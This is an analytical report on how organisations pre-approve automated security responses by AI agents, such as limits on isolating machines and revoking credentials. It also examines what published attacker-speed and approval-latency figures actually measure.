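An organisation can contain intruders quickly and still keep a human decision if a person approves types of action before an incident. Under this approach, called pre-authorisation, the person also sets the conditions under which software may take those actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives a sample rule for isolating devices. After a high-confidence detection, the software may isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own. A person must approve isolating any server or any further workstations.

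If the detection in the 3:00 a.m. example had met that standard, the finance workstation would have gone offline at about 3:10 instead of 3:26. A person would still have made the decision, perhaps weeks earlier and during office hours. That person could have asked the finance department when payroll runs and which machines it needs, which is hard to do in the middle of the night. But they couldn't have known about later changes, such as a server migration that started that evening.

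*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) makes a similar proposal for electricity grids, where people would approve constraints on the software instead of each response. The constraints cover which actions the software may take, which equipment it must never alter, how long an action may last before a person must renew it, and what happens if the software's sensors fail. In the paper's example, the software may isolate part of a substation's network but may not change the settings of the relays that protect the physical equipment.

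Government guidance also tends to favour advance approval, but it is ambiguous. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop is reversible but changes the laptop's state, so an organisation could cite the guidance either for approving isolation in advance or for requiring human approval each time.

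### Sorting actions by reversibility

Most versions of pre-authorisation let software take actions that are easy to reverse and leave the rest to people. Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, argue that the decision to automate a response should depend on how hard the response would be to undo if it were wrong, not on how serious the alert is. They work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, so they have less to gain from the argument than the vendors do.

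They describe the speed problem as urgently as any vendor does. They define decision latency as the time between an alert firing and an authorised action taking effect. They cite JadePuffer, a ransomware operation run by an AI agent. After a login attempt failed, the agent took 31 seconds to find another way in. They write that if an attacker can complete a cycle of observing and acting while the defender is still deciding, "you have already lost the engagement".

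Yet they would have a person approve the isolation of production hosts (the machines that run live services), the revocation of privileged credentials and the blocking of network segments. They would have software sort alerts, search logs, gather evidence and draft detection rules, none of which cuts off anyone's access. Decision latency includes triage and the search for evidence as well as approval latency, and their proposal shortens the first two. A person would still have to approve these containment actions against an intruder who had stolen an administrator's password and reached a live server. Their principle might well allow software to isolate an ordinary laptop, but they don't discuss that case.

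Badlani and Bansal also point out that reversibility depends on the environment as well as the action. Revoking a credential is easy to reverse if the company reissues credentials automatically. If a replacement requires a support ticket and takes two business days, the employee is locked out for that time, even if the security product has an undo button. A company therefore can't copy another company's list of reversible actions without checking how long each reversal would take on its own systems.

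Zeltser's narrower technical test is whether the AI can undo every change in the same system with the authority it already has. Isolating a machine passes because the AI can reconnect it, but killing a suspicious program fails because whatever was in its memory is lost, possibly including the only evidence of the attack. He separately asks how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could reverse it faster than the damage spreads.

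Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, draw the line elsewhere. Their prototype, built at Indiana University, uses a trained decision policy to investigate suspicious logins and a language model to explain the result to an analyst. They describe three tiers of authority:

- The software gathers information without asking anyone.
- It carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second language-model agent has checked the evidence.
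- A person must approve anything they class as irreversible, which includes disconnecting a host and shutting down a network segment.

Every proposed action comes with a script for reversing it. The design also tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network first, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates names into network addresses.

The paper is inconsistent about the middle tier. Elsewhere, Vallabhaneni and colleagues write that the system can't change any infrastructure until a person clicks to approve. Their tests don't resolve this, because they covered data loading, alerting, detection and speed, but not the tiers. The abstract gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that includes human approval, but the timings stop when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so they leave out the time the person takes to decide. The language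 model spends 3.78 of those seconds writing its explanation.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, by contrast, give quarantining a single host as an example of an action that is reversible within minutes. The four proposals therefore divide the work quite differently:

| Proposal | Software may do alone | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Zeltser's sample rule | Isolate up to five workstations on a high-confidence detection | Isolating any server or a sixth workstation |
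| Kang and colleagues' example | Isolate devices outside live production | Actions on production identities and customer-facing services (two approvals) |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Quarantine an inbox | Disconnecting any host or shutting down a segment |
| Badlani and Bansal | Sort alerts and gather evidence | Isolating production hosts and revoking privileged credentials |

Some of this disagreement is about what "reversible" means. Reconnecting a machine restores the connection but not the work people lost while it was offline, and the term can refer to either. Ghanem treats reversibility as only one of five criteria, another of which is the time available for the decision.

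### Limits written into the approval

A confidence threshold sets how sure the software must be before it acts alone. In the worked example from Roy and Singh's prototype, the model gave a score of 0.74 to the explanation that someone was misusing a stolen login. The software would have isolated the workstation at a threshold of 0.7 and asked the analyst at 0.9. But a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of such alerts are real attacks unless someone has checked past scores against actual outcomes. Badlani and Bansal instead set their threshold on measured accuracy, separately for each type of alert.

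Even systems that score well in tests make a fair number of mistakes. On eight days of recorded network activity, Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system had a precision of 0.91, so about nine in every hundred of its attack verdicts were wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for laptops but too high for servers.

VentureBeat describes deployments in which AI agents sort alerts by themselves but a person must approve containment whenever severity is high. This rule is cautious, but it delays containment of the attacks that can do the most damage. Zeltser's rule depends more on the target, so software could isolate a workstation immediately even in a very serious attack.

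Lists of protected systems stop software from disconnecting the machines whose loss would do the most harm, which are often the ones intruders want. In the 3:00 a.m. example, the software could isolate the workstation but would need approval to isolate the finance database. If the intruder already has a separate way into the database, pre-authorisation saves no time in isolating it, even though it matters more than the workstation.

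A cap on the number of actions limits the damage from one bad judgement. Kang and colleagues imagine a company whose clocks drift apart during maintenance. One-time login codes depend on accurate clocks, so many employees' codes fail at once. A security agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. Nobody has capped how many accounts it can affect, and the request for human attention arrives after the lockout.

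Zeltser's limit of five would have kept a similar mistake with workstations small. But if ransomware reaches forty workstations at once, thirty-five of them wait for approval. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether the software has detected a large attack or made a large mistake. The limit also applies per incident, so a faulty detection rule that opened a separate incident for every machine could disconnect the whole office without ever reaching it. A second limit on total disconnections per hour would guard against that.

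Time limits deal with mistakes that nobody notices. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose ending an automatic action after a fixed period unless a person renews it. In the 3:00 a.m. example, provisional containment might take the workstation offline at 3:10 and reconnect it at 3:40 unless the analyst confirmed the isolation. If the analyst slept through the call, the employee would have the machine back within half an hour after a false alert, but an intruder would also regain access after a real one.

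The alternative is to keep the machine isolated until someone releases it. In Zeltser's sample, the on-call lead gets a page whenever the software isolates a machine, and help desk staff can reconnect it within minutes. This lets the person who lost access start the review, which works well for an employee with a laptop but less well for a server that runs jobs overnight. The choice between the two defaults depends on how the harm from a returning intruder compares with the harm from leaving a machine offline by mistake.

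### Trial running before authority

Badlani and Bansal would start an agent in shadow mode, in which it makes a recommendation on every alert but takes no action. The team compares these recommendations with its own decisions. Once the agent is accurate enough on one type of alert, it is allowed to act on that type only. VentureBeat suggests checking an agent against human decisions for 30 days, starting with work where a mistake is recoverable.

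Zeltser starts one step further along, with the AI preparing each isolation and an analyst approving it. Accurate isolations over a quarter are grounds for letting the AI act alone within the limits, and two false ones in a quarter are grounds for withdrawing that authority. The authority also expires unless the person responsible renews it, and the AI must then ask for approval again. Replacing the AI model reopens the decision too, because the record of accurate isolations came from the old model.

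Three months without an error may be weaker evidence of the software's reliability than it seems. If the software proposes 20 isolations in that period and is wrong 10% of the time, it still has about a one in eight chance of getting all 20 right. A small company might need years to collect enough cases to estimate the error rate reliably, and the company would probably have changed the model by then.

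The record's accuracy also depends on how well people check it. Analysts in Bono's trial accepted more than half of the false alarms that Microsoft's agent presented. If approvers do the same with isolations, and nobody investigates further, mistaken isolations will be recorded as successes. Shadow mode is better in this respect if analysts decide before seeing the recommendation, but it can't show what an isolation would break because nothing goes offline. A trial could combine the two by starting with independent judgements and then moving to supervised isolations of a few unimportant machines.

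Badlani and Bansal also worry about the period after the trial. If software handles 80% of triage, analysts may lose the skill to judge whether it is doing the job properly. They recommend sending analysts a representative sample of the alerts the software handled, not only the hardest cases.

### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues combine these limits using an idea from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which it may drive itself. Their security version has four parts: the assets the software may act on (A), the times when it may act (T), the sensitivity of the data involved (D) and the permitted responses (P). The software's authority is a subset of A × T × D × P, the set of all possible combinations. An organisation can therefore let the software isolate a test server during normal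 operation but not during maintenance.

The software's authority also depends on which of four control states it is in. In the first, it may only advise. In the second, it may act if it can reverse the action within a set time. In the third, it may take high-impact actions that someone authorised in advance and will review afterwards. In the fourth, it must halt. Kang and colleagues also propose measuring whether supervision is real by the probability that a qualified person could override the action within a set time. An organisation can estimate this probability from its records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. At a company with no night shift, it would be close to zero overnight.

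They test the framework on an imagined case. A security agent detects many files being renamed on a critical application server, a common sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses to sign in. But the renaming is part of an approved bulk migration, and the agent's response takes down a customer-facing service.

In the audit that follows, the logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback works. The only failed check is on the operating conditions, because nobody had told the system about the migration. Kang and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the organisation that deployed the agent. They propose three remedies:

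- The agent should only advise when information about planned changes is missing.
- It should need two independent signs of ransomware before containing anything.
- It should lose its authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset.

This is a thought experiment, so the audit results follow from its assumptions. It is still a good test of pre-authorisation, because an analyst might have known the missing fact, which a rule written last month could not contain. The first remedy supplies that fact by connecting the software to the calendar of planned changes, but it works only for migrations that someone remembered to enter. The second remedy, having the software look for another sign before it acts, would probably have helped here, but real ransomware would keep encrypting files in the meantime.

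The scenario also shows that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Kang and colleagues treat the agent's response as reversible, yet elsewhere they use freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. Their rules normally forbid isolating production machines, but allow it when there is strong evidence of ransomware and recent proof that the systems involved are in their expected state. A mass renaming of files could look like strong evidence, so the exception might allow the same mistake.

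### Stale conditions and unforeseen cases

Conditions can go out of date without anyone deciding to change them. For example, a team starts running a customer service from a machine listed as a workstation, or the company stops reissuing credentials automatically, so a previously harmless action now causes a two-day lockout. The rule still permits the action, but its effects are no longer the ones that were approved. Expiry dates force a review, but if a manager forgets to renew the approval for isolating laptops, the software goes back to requiring approval each time, and the company may discover this only when an alert goes unanswered at night.

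Other cases were never covered by the rules, so the outcome depends on what the software does by default. Yazdinejad and colleagues would have the software ask a person or reduce its own authority when confidence is too low, or when the time taken, the risk or the effect on other organisations is too great. Kang and colleagues have the software revert to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing. Both defaults bring back the wait for approval that pre-authorisation was meant to remove.

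An article from the Modern War Institute argues that military AI agents should do nothing by default, since an irreversible strike should never go ahead just because nobody objected. The same reasoning applies to deleting data, but it applies less well to isolating a laptop, because doing nothing leaves the intruder connected. An attacker who learned the rules could also exploit this default, for example by timing an attack for a maintenance window or by first disabling the feed of planned changes.

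Some defaults fall between waiting and full isolation. For the mass lockout, Kang and colleagues suggest slowing down login attempts, asking users for further proof of identity, or blocking only the suspicious source. An organisation could approve measures like these in advance for cases its rules don't cover, while a person decides whether to go further. They would slow some intruders without stopping them, and an employee caught by mistake could usually keep working.

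## What attacker speed figures measure

The attacker speed figure people quote most often is CrowdStrike's average breakout time, now 29 minutes. Breakout time measures only how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. Stealing data and encrypting files are separate events, and published times for those range from minutes to days.

### Breakout times since 2017

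The table below gives CrowdStrike's averages by the year of the intrusions, which is usually the year before the report that announced them. The 2017 figure comes from Columbus. The figures for 2018 and 2019, and the all-intruder figure for 2021, come from the post in which CrowdStrike defended its 1-10-60 rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives the 2020 figure, and a chart in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the eCrime figures from 2021 onward. "eCrime" is CrowdStrike's label for financially motivated attackers, as distinct from state-backed ones.

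| Year of data | All intruders | eCrime only |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | – |
| 2018 | about 4 h 30 min | 9 h 42 min |
| 2019 | about 9 h | – |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | – |
| 2021 | about 2 h 30 min (to August) | 98 min |
| 2022 | – | 84 min |
| 2023 | – | 62 min |
| 2024 | – | 48 min |
| 2025 | – | 29 min |

The average for all intruders rose to about nine hours before it fell. CrowdStrike attributed the rise largely to a rapid increase in eCrime attackers, who were less skilled than state-backed ones. CrowdStrike (2019) ranked five types of attacker by their 2018 averages. Russian state groups were the fastest, at just under 19 minutes. North Korean groups took 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups four hours and Iranian groups just over five hours. eCrime attackers were the slowest, at 9 hours 42 minutes.

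An average like this can rise when the mix of attackers changes, even if none of them slows down. If Russian state groups and criminals each carried out half of all intrusions at their 2018 speeds, the average would be about five hours. If the criminals' share then rose to four-fifths, with both groups moving at the same speeds as before, the average would be nearly eight hours.

The series breaks again in 2021, when the headline figure changed from all intruders to eCrime alone. The average time for all intruders fell 44% from 2020 to 2021. The headline figure fell 63%, from 4 hours 28 minutes to 98 minutes, because the 2021 figure covered only eCrime.

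The acceleration is still real. The eCrime column falls at every step, and the 2025 average is about a twentieth of the 2018 average. But some organisations have faced averages under twenty minutes for at least eight years, because Russian state groups were already that fast. CrowdStrike pointed out in 2021 that such speeds used to concern mainly organisations that interested foreign states, and that criminals had made them a concern for all organisations.

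Security Magazine's *Average breakout time for intrusive activity is 62 minutes* (2024) gives an average breakout time of 79 minutes for 2022, while CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) gives 84. The 79-minute figure comes from a separate threat hunting report that CrowdStrike published in August 2023, and Dark Reading's *Attacker Breakout Time Shrinks Again, Underscoring Need for Automation* (2023) described it as a fall from 84 minutes in 2022. CrowdStrike's latest hunting report covers July to June. If the 2023 edition did too, its figure covers half of 2022 and half of 2023, and 84 is the right number for calendar year 2022.

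### What "65% faster" means

CrowdStrike (2026) described the fall from 48 minutes to 29 as a 65% increase in speed. This is correct because an intruder who needs 29 minutes moves about 1.65 times as fast as one who needs 48. But the time available to the defender shrank by only 40%. Treating the 65% as a reduction in time would wrongly suggest that the defender has 17 minutes.

CrowdStrike's full report gives the longer trend as a reduction in time, roughly 70% between 2021 and 2025, whereas the one-year figure of 65% is an increase in speed. Defenders lost 69 minutes over the whole period, 19 of them in 2025. Comparing the two percentages directly makes it look as if nearly all the change came in 2025.

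The times in minutes are more useful than either percentage because approval latency is also measured in minutes. The fifteen minutes the analyst took in the 3:00 a.m. example would take up about a third of a 48-minute breakout time and about half of a 29-minute one.

### An average and a record

For 2025, CrowdStrike published the average time attackers took to move to a second machine and the fastest time, 27 seconds. It gave no median, distribution or number of intrusions with these figures. In its 2019 announcement, CrowdStrike cited more than 30,000 intrusions in 2018 but did not state how many included a move to a second machine that it could time.

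Nobody can tell how often a given delay would be too long without knowing the distribution of breakout times. If nine of ten intruders break out after ten minutes and the other takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, but isolating the first machine after fifteen minutes would be too late in nine of the ten cases. If all ten take between 25 and 33 minutes, the average could still be 29, but the same isolation would be in time in every case.

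The average breakout time is probably longer than the typical one. Breakout times can't fall below zero but can run to days, so a few slow intruders tend to pull the average up. CrowdStrike's 2018 data offer some support for this, since some eCrime attackers were as fast as the fastest state attackers even though the eCrime group averaged nearly ten hours. If the pattern still holds, the typical breakout takes less than the 29-minute average, and CrowdStrike would strengthen the case for speed by publishing the median.

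Another problem works in the opposite direction. An intruder who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time, so presumably doesn't count towards the average. Some of these intruders found what they wanted on the first machine, and defenders stopped others. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders, a larger share of those who break out will be fast, and the average will fall even if no attacker has sped up. This could affect CrowdStrike's figures a good deal, because the company watches networks whose owners pay it to stop intruders early. The published numbers aren't enough to estimate the effect.

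The 27-second figure comes from a single intrusion, so it shows that such a fast breakout is possible but not how common it is. Records also tend to fall as a company observes more intrusions, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case. The fastest case in CrowdStrike's 2023 report took seven minutes, according to KBI Media's *CrowdStrike 2023 Threat Hunting Report Shows Adversary Breakout Time Falls* (2023). Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave the later records as 51 and then 27 seconds in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026). A fall this steep probably does reflect faster attackers, but it doesn't show what an ordinary organisation should expect.

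Other companies disclose more. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases from the year to October 2025, gives medians for several timings and comes with the raw data. Its closest equivalent to breakout time is how long intruders take to target Active Directory, the system that controls logins on many company networks. The median was 3.4 hours, seven times CrowdStrike's average. The two figures are compatible, because an intruder may reach an ordinary second machine long before targeting the login servers. Sophos also sees different victims, with 84% of its cases coming from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. SANS, a security training organisation, cautions that each company's statistics reflect the cases it sees.

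Sophos says attackers now reach Active Directory 70% faster, and this percentage is also ambiguous. The previous median was about eleven hours if the time fell by 70%, and about six if the speed rose by 70%.

### Theft without spreading

An intruder can do serious damage without moving to a second machine. In 2025, a group that CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of a US law firm to let it control a workstation remotely. The group takes files only from the first machine and the shared folders already accessible from it, so breakout time doesn't apply to its attacks.

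CrowdStrike reports in its summary that data theft began within four minutes. Its detailed timeline shows that a firewall blocked the first attempt before the three-minute mark. The intruder started another attempt at about four minutes, and it was still under way almost 86 minutes after the intruder got in, though CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the theft was complete. The four-minute figure therefore marks when the loss could begin. If the intruder had copied files at a steady rate, isolating the workstation fifteen minutes after that point would still have saved about four-fifths of them. It would have saved less if the intruder took the most valuable files first.

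Theft from cloud applications can be just as fast. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, again without lateral movement. Isolating the employee's laptop might not have stopped the theft, because the intruder was using the account. Disabling the account might not have stopped it either, because an access token valid for an hour would have outlasted the theft.

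Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents that its Unit 42 team investigated. It reports that attackers went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", four times faster than the year before. KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) attributes the 72 minutes to the fastest 25% of intrusions, down from 285 minutes, and SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* does the same, although the report's own wording suggests a few extreme cases, like CrowdStrike's record. A figure for the fastest 25% is much more useful for planning than a record because it describes roughly one major intrusion in four, though at least three-quarters of the intrusions took longer.

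In Sophos's cases, theft came about 79 hours after the attack began. Palo Alto Networks reports 72 minutes, but its figure covers only the fastest quarter of cases, while Sophos describes its cases as a whole. That difference explains some of the gap, but a company could still justify almost any approval policy by choosing which figure to use.

Sophos also found that attackers stole data 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack. In a case like that, nobody receives a recommendation to contain the intruder until after the theft. Removing the approval step can then prevent only further theft or encryption, so earlier detection would help more.

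### The 22-second handover

In some criminal attacks, one group breaks in and passes its access to a second, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives the median time between the break-in and this handover as 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

The change comes mostly from how the groups work together. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, which took time. Now it often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, and the second group can then start whenever it likes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand. It also reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations,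 up from 4% in 2022.

The 22-second figure means that a security team can no longer rely on a quiet period after a minor infection, but it isn't the time a defender has to contain the attack. A SOC that left a routine malware alert until the next morning might once have cleaned the machine before anyone bought access to it. Mandiant now advises treating such alerts as urgent and removing the intruder before the second group begins work. That mainly requires faster triage. In the 70-minute case, there would have been ample time for a fifteen-minute approval if someone had taken the first alert seriously.

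### Ransomware has slowed down

Ransomware attackers were taking longer even as breakout times fell. Huntress (2026), an annual report drawing on more than four million devices, put the average time to ransom at 20 hours in 2025, up from 17. Huntress attributes the increase to attackers who move quietly to avoid detection and spend longer finding and copying valuable data. More victims can now restore their files from backups, so attackers can use stolen data as another way to threaten them.

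Intruders may well be spreading sooner and then taking more care over their next steps. If so, a short breakout time doesn't mean defenders have equally little time to stop ransomware. An organisation that notices the intruder in the first few hours has time to ask a person to approve each containment action, provided the intruder isn't doing other damage in the meantime.

Many organisations notice an attack much later. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers, slightly more often than from its own staff. Once encryption has started, the 20 hours are over and only seconds or minutes may remain, as in Darktrace's 2016 case. The same attack can therefore leave a day for approval or almost no time, depending on when the first convincing alert arrives.

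Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts took place outside working hours, which it defines as 8:00 a.m. to 6:00 p.m. on weekdays. About 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so that is the share we would expect if attacks were spread evenly through the week. The excess is small for data theft but substantial for ransomware, which was about three times as likely to be deployed in any given hour outside working time as in a working hour.

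Sophos's figures are better evidence that attacks cluster at night than Darktrace's 76% is. Sophos also found that 37% of the 321 attacks since 2023 that it could time began between 11:00 p.m. and 3:00 a.m., which is only a sixth of the day. Attackers may choose these hours deliberately, or they may simply work a normal day several time zones away. Either way, a SOC staffed only during office hours would be empty during about seven in eight ransomware deployments.

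### Dwell time

Advocates of faster containment rarely mention dwell time, which is much longer than the times they usually cite. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Sophos reported a median of three days, but most of its cases came from customers whose networks it was already monitoring. The median for those customers was two days, compared with five for organisations that called in its incident response team.

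Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers have diverged, with criminals seeking an immediate effect while spies and fraudulent employees try to stay hidden. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant also reports that, compared with 2024, slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week and more took between a week and six months to discover.

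Dwell time depends on both the attacker and the defender, so a short dwell time doesn't show whether the defence worked. It can fall because a SOC finds intruders sooner, or because an intruder encrypts everything on the second day and leaves a ransom note. Sophos attributes the fall in its own figure to both faster attackers and faster defenders.

If a spy has been reading a company's email for four months, fifteen more minutes will usually add very little to the loss. Acting too quickly may make things worse, because cutting off one machine can warn an intruder who has other ways in. But dwell time ends at discovery and approval latency begins afterwards, so a median dwell time of 14 days doesn't show that waiting for approval is generally harmless. An intruder who has waited quietly for two weeks may set off the first alert by starting to encrypt files.

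### Attacks run by AI in 2026

The averages above all come from 2025 or earlier. CrowdStrike credits AI with accelerating attacks in 2025, but other companies found little sign of this. Sophos confirmed one case in which an attacker used generative AI, a fake video that the victim reported before it did any harm. Mandiant didn't regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

In September 2026, Meyers said that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that (Nicole, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, 2026). By late October, according to Columbus, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in all of the first half. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig, in an analysis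 published on 1 July, judged JadePuffer to be the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out itself.

Reports of these attacks time very different things:

| Attack | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Argentine healthcare organisation | From a blocked attempt to a new one | 29 seconds |
| JadePuffer | From a failed login to a working alternative | 31 seconds |
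| Amazon's decoy system | A complete attack | 12 min 42 s |
| Argentine healthcare organisation | From the new attempt to extracting five scrambled passwords | 17 minutes |
| Vault Panda, a Chinese group | 1,100 commands | 58 minutes |
| Unit 42's case | A complete intrusion into a company | under 10 hours |

One of the two complete attacks took more than forty times as long as the other. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described the faster one at CrowdStrike's conference in September. It took place in July on a decoy, a system that Amazon runs to attract and study attackers. The agent completed 94 steps without a syntax error in 12 minutes 42 seconds, about one step every eight seconds, and could respond to what it saw in less than half a second. Because a decoy is meant to let attackers in, the total is closer to the time an agent needs when nobody obstructs it.

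The slower attack hit a real company. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) reports Palo Alto Networks' estimate that the work would normally take people about two weeks. The speed-up is roughly eightfold if that means two 40-hour working weeks, and more than thirtyfold if it means two calendar weeks. The agents had to work through several of the company's systems, and its controls blocked some of their changes. Ten hours is long enough for a person to approve many containment actions if the SOC notices the attack.

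The half-minute figures measure how quickly an agent recovers after a setback. An agent that needs 29 seconds per attempt could make about thirty attempts in the fifteen minutes an analyst takes to approve one action. This speed matters much more when several machines must be isolated in sequence than when only one must be. If the agent has already moved to a second machine when the analyst approves isolating the first, a separate approval for the second gives it another fifteen minutes. Against such an attacker, a SOC that wants human approval would do better to ask for it once for the whole incident than once for each machine.

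### The retirement of breakout time

CrowdStrike introduced breakout time in 2018 and is now moving away from it because, its executives say, AI agents have left no gap to measure. This explanation is weak because seconds are as easy to measure as hours, and none of the attacks in the table shows that the gap has disappeared. If breakouts now usually take seconds, CrowdStrike could prove it by publishing the distribution of breakout times.

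More seriously, breakout time doesn't cover attacks such as those on the law firm and the cloud account. CrowdStrike observes that intruders who take over an identity can reach sensitive data without lateral movement. The more attackers work this way, the less useful breakout time is as a measure of the danger an organisation faces. CrowdStrike's hunting report also used to cover only manual intrusions but now includes automated attacks, and an average over both kinds wouldn't be comparable with the earlier averages.

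Meyers told Columbus that CrowdStrike was still debating a replacement internally. Columbus lists six candidates, two of which time the attacker: Mandiant's handover time and the number of commands an attacker issues in a given period. The command rate measures how active an agent is, but defenders can't derive a deadline from it, because an attacker may issue a thousand commands without accomplishing anything or delete a database with one.

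Despite its faults, breakout time was a figure outsiders could compare from one year to the next. If CrowdStrike stops publishing it without offering a substitute, it will be harder to check the claim that defenders have no time left for human approval.

### Which deadline applies to which loss

The time available for approval depends on the loss an organisation is trying to prevent:

| Loss | Relevant measure | Current figure |
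|---|---|---|
| Spread to a second machine | Breakout time | 29 minutes on average for eCrime in 2025 |
| Theft from the first machine or a cloud account | Time to the first theft | About four or five minutes in two fast cases |
| Theft in major intrusions generally | Time from entry to theft | 72 minutes in the fastest quarter |
| Encryption that has not yet begun | Time to ransom | 20 hours on average |
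| Encryption already under way | Speed of the ransomware | Seconds to minutes |
| Long-term spying | No good measure, but dwell time gives the scale | 122 days (median) |

For most organisations, breakout time indicates how soon containment will get harder, because the SOC will then have two machines to contain instead of one. Theft and encryption cause the larger losses. A company that mainly fears ransomware has much longer than 29 minutes to respond if it detects the intruder early, though a law firm with confidential files on every partner's laptop may have less.

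Except for ransomware speed, these figures measure time from the break-in, while the approval delay starts only when a recommendation reaches a person. If the alert arrives five minutes after the break-in and triage takes another four, a 29-minute breakout leaves twenty minutes for approval, which is enough for the analyst in the 3:00 a.m. example. If the first alert is for the lateral movement itself, as it nearly was in that example, it is too late to prevent the breakout, and the approver must instead act before theft or encryption.

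The 27-second record is the least relevant to approval. In the QNET incident, Microsoft's software took 128 seconds from the first alerts to isolate a workstation without human approval. An intruder who moves on after 27 seconds would have left more than a minute and a half before the isolation.

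## How approval delay is measured and how long it takes

To compare approval delay with an attacker's speed, a SOC needs to know exactly when the delay starts and stops. The times below are the ones it would need to record in the 3:00 a.m. example. The times when the first alert fires, when it reaches the SOC and when the analyst opens the request are new assumptions.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Intruder logs in to the workstation (first compromise) | 3:00 |
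| Detection software raises its first alert | 3:08 |
| Alert reaches the SOC's queue | 3:09 |
| Recommendation to isolate reaches the analyst | 3:10 |
| Analyst opens it | 3:14 |
| Analyst approves | 3:25 |
| Isolation takes effect | 3:26 |

If the phone rings at 3:10 and the analyst approves the isolation at 3:25, the approval latency is fifteen minutes. Latency is measured from the ring, even if the analyst is asleep. If it were measured from when the analyst opened the request, someone who slept for two hours and then approved the isolation in ten seconds would have a latency of ten seconds.

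The opening time is still useful to record because it divides the fifteen minutes into four spent reaching the analyst and eleven spent deciding. A night shift would remove most of the four minutes. Shortening the decision would require a different change, such as listing in the request what the workstation does and who uses it.

### What the usual averages include

SOCs tend to report their speed as a handful of averages, and companies define them differently. These are common definitions, applied to the example:

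| Average | Common definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First compromise to first alert | 8 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | Alert reaching the SOC to a person opening it | 5 minutes |
| Time to respond | First alert to the SOC's first action | 6 or 17 minutes |
| Time to contain | First alert to containment taking effect | 18 minutes |

Time to respond is 6 minutes if opening the request counts as an action, and 17 minutes if only the decision counts. Time to contain would be 26 minutes if the SOC counted from the first compromise.

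None of the four metrics measures approval latency on its own. Time to acknowledge includes only the first four of the analyst's fifteen minutes. Time to contain includes all fifteen, but also three minutes of other work. Another SOC could also take 18 minutes to contain an intruder, with 16 spent investigating, one getting approval and one isolating the machine. Removing the approval step would save the first SOC fifteen minutes and the second only one, yet both would report the same average time to contain.

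CrowdStrike made a similar complaint about dwell time when explaining why it introduced breakout time. Organisations could see from dwell time that they were slow to find intruders, but it didn't divide the attack into stages they could act on. Time to respond and time to contain likewise don't divide the defender's response into stages. Columbus describes a remedy, "stage clocks", which time each step of a response separately. A stage clock for approval would have to stop at the decision, unlike the timings for Vallabhaneni and colleagues' prototype.

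### Nights, unanswered requests and drills

A SOC can record approval latency correctly and still get a misleading average. Suppose it sends 100 requests in a month. Analysts answer the 80 that arrive during working hours in three minutes each, and the 20 that arrive outside working hours in an hour each. The average is about 14 minutes and the median is three, so neither reflects the hour-long wait outside working hours.

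In Sophos's cases, 88% of ransomware deployments took place outside working hours. If this SOC's requests to stop ransomware arrived at the same times as those deployments, it would wait an average of about 53 minutes for approval, nearly four times its reported figure. The SOC should report approval delays separately for working hours and other hours.

The average decision time excludes requests that nobody answers. If analysts answer eight requests in five minutes each and never answer two others, the average is still five minutes. A SOC could even improve its average by ignoring difficult requests. The share of all requests answered within five, fifteen or thirty minutes is a better measure because unanswered requests count as failures.

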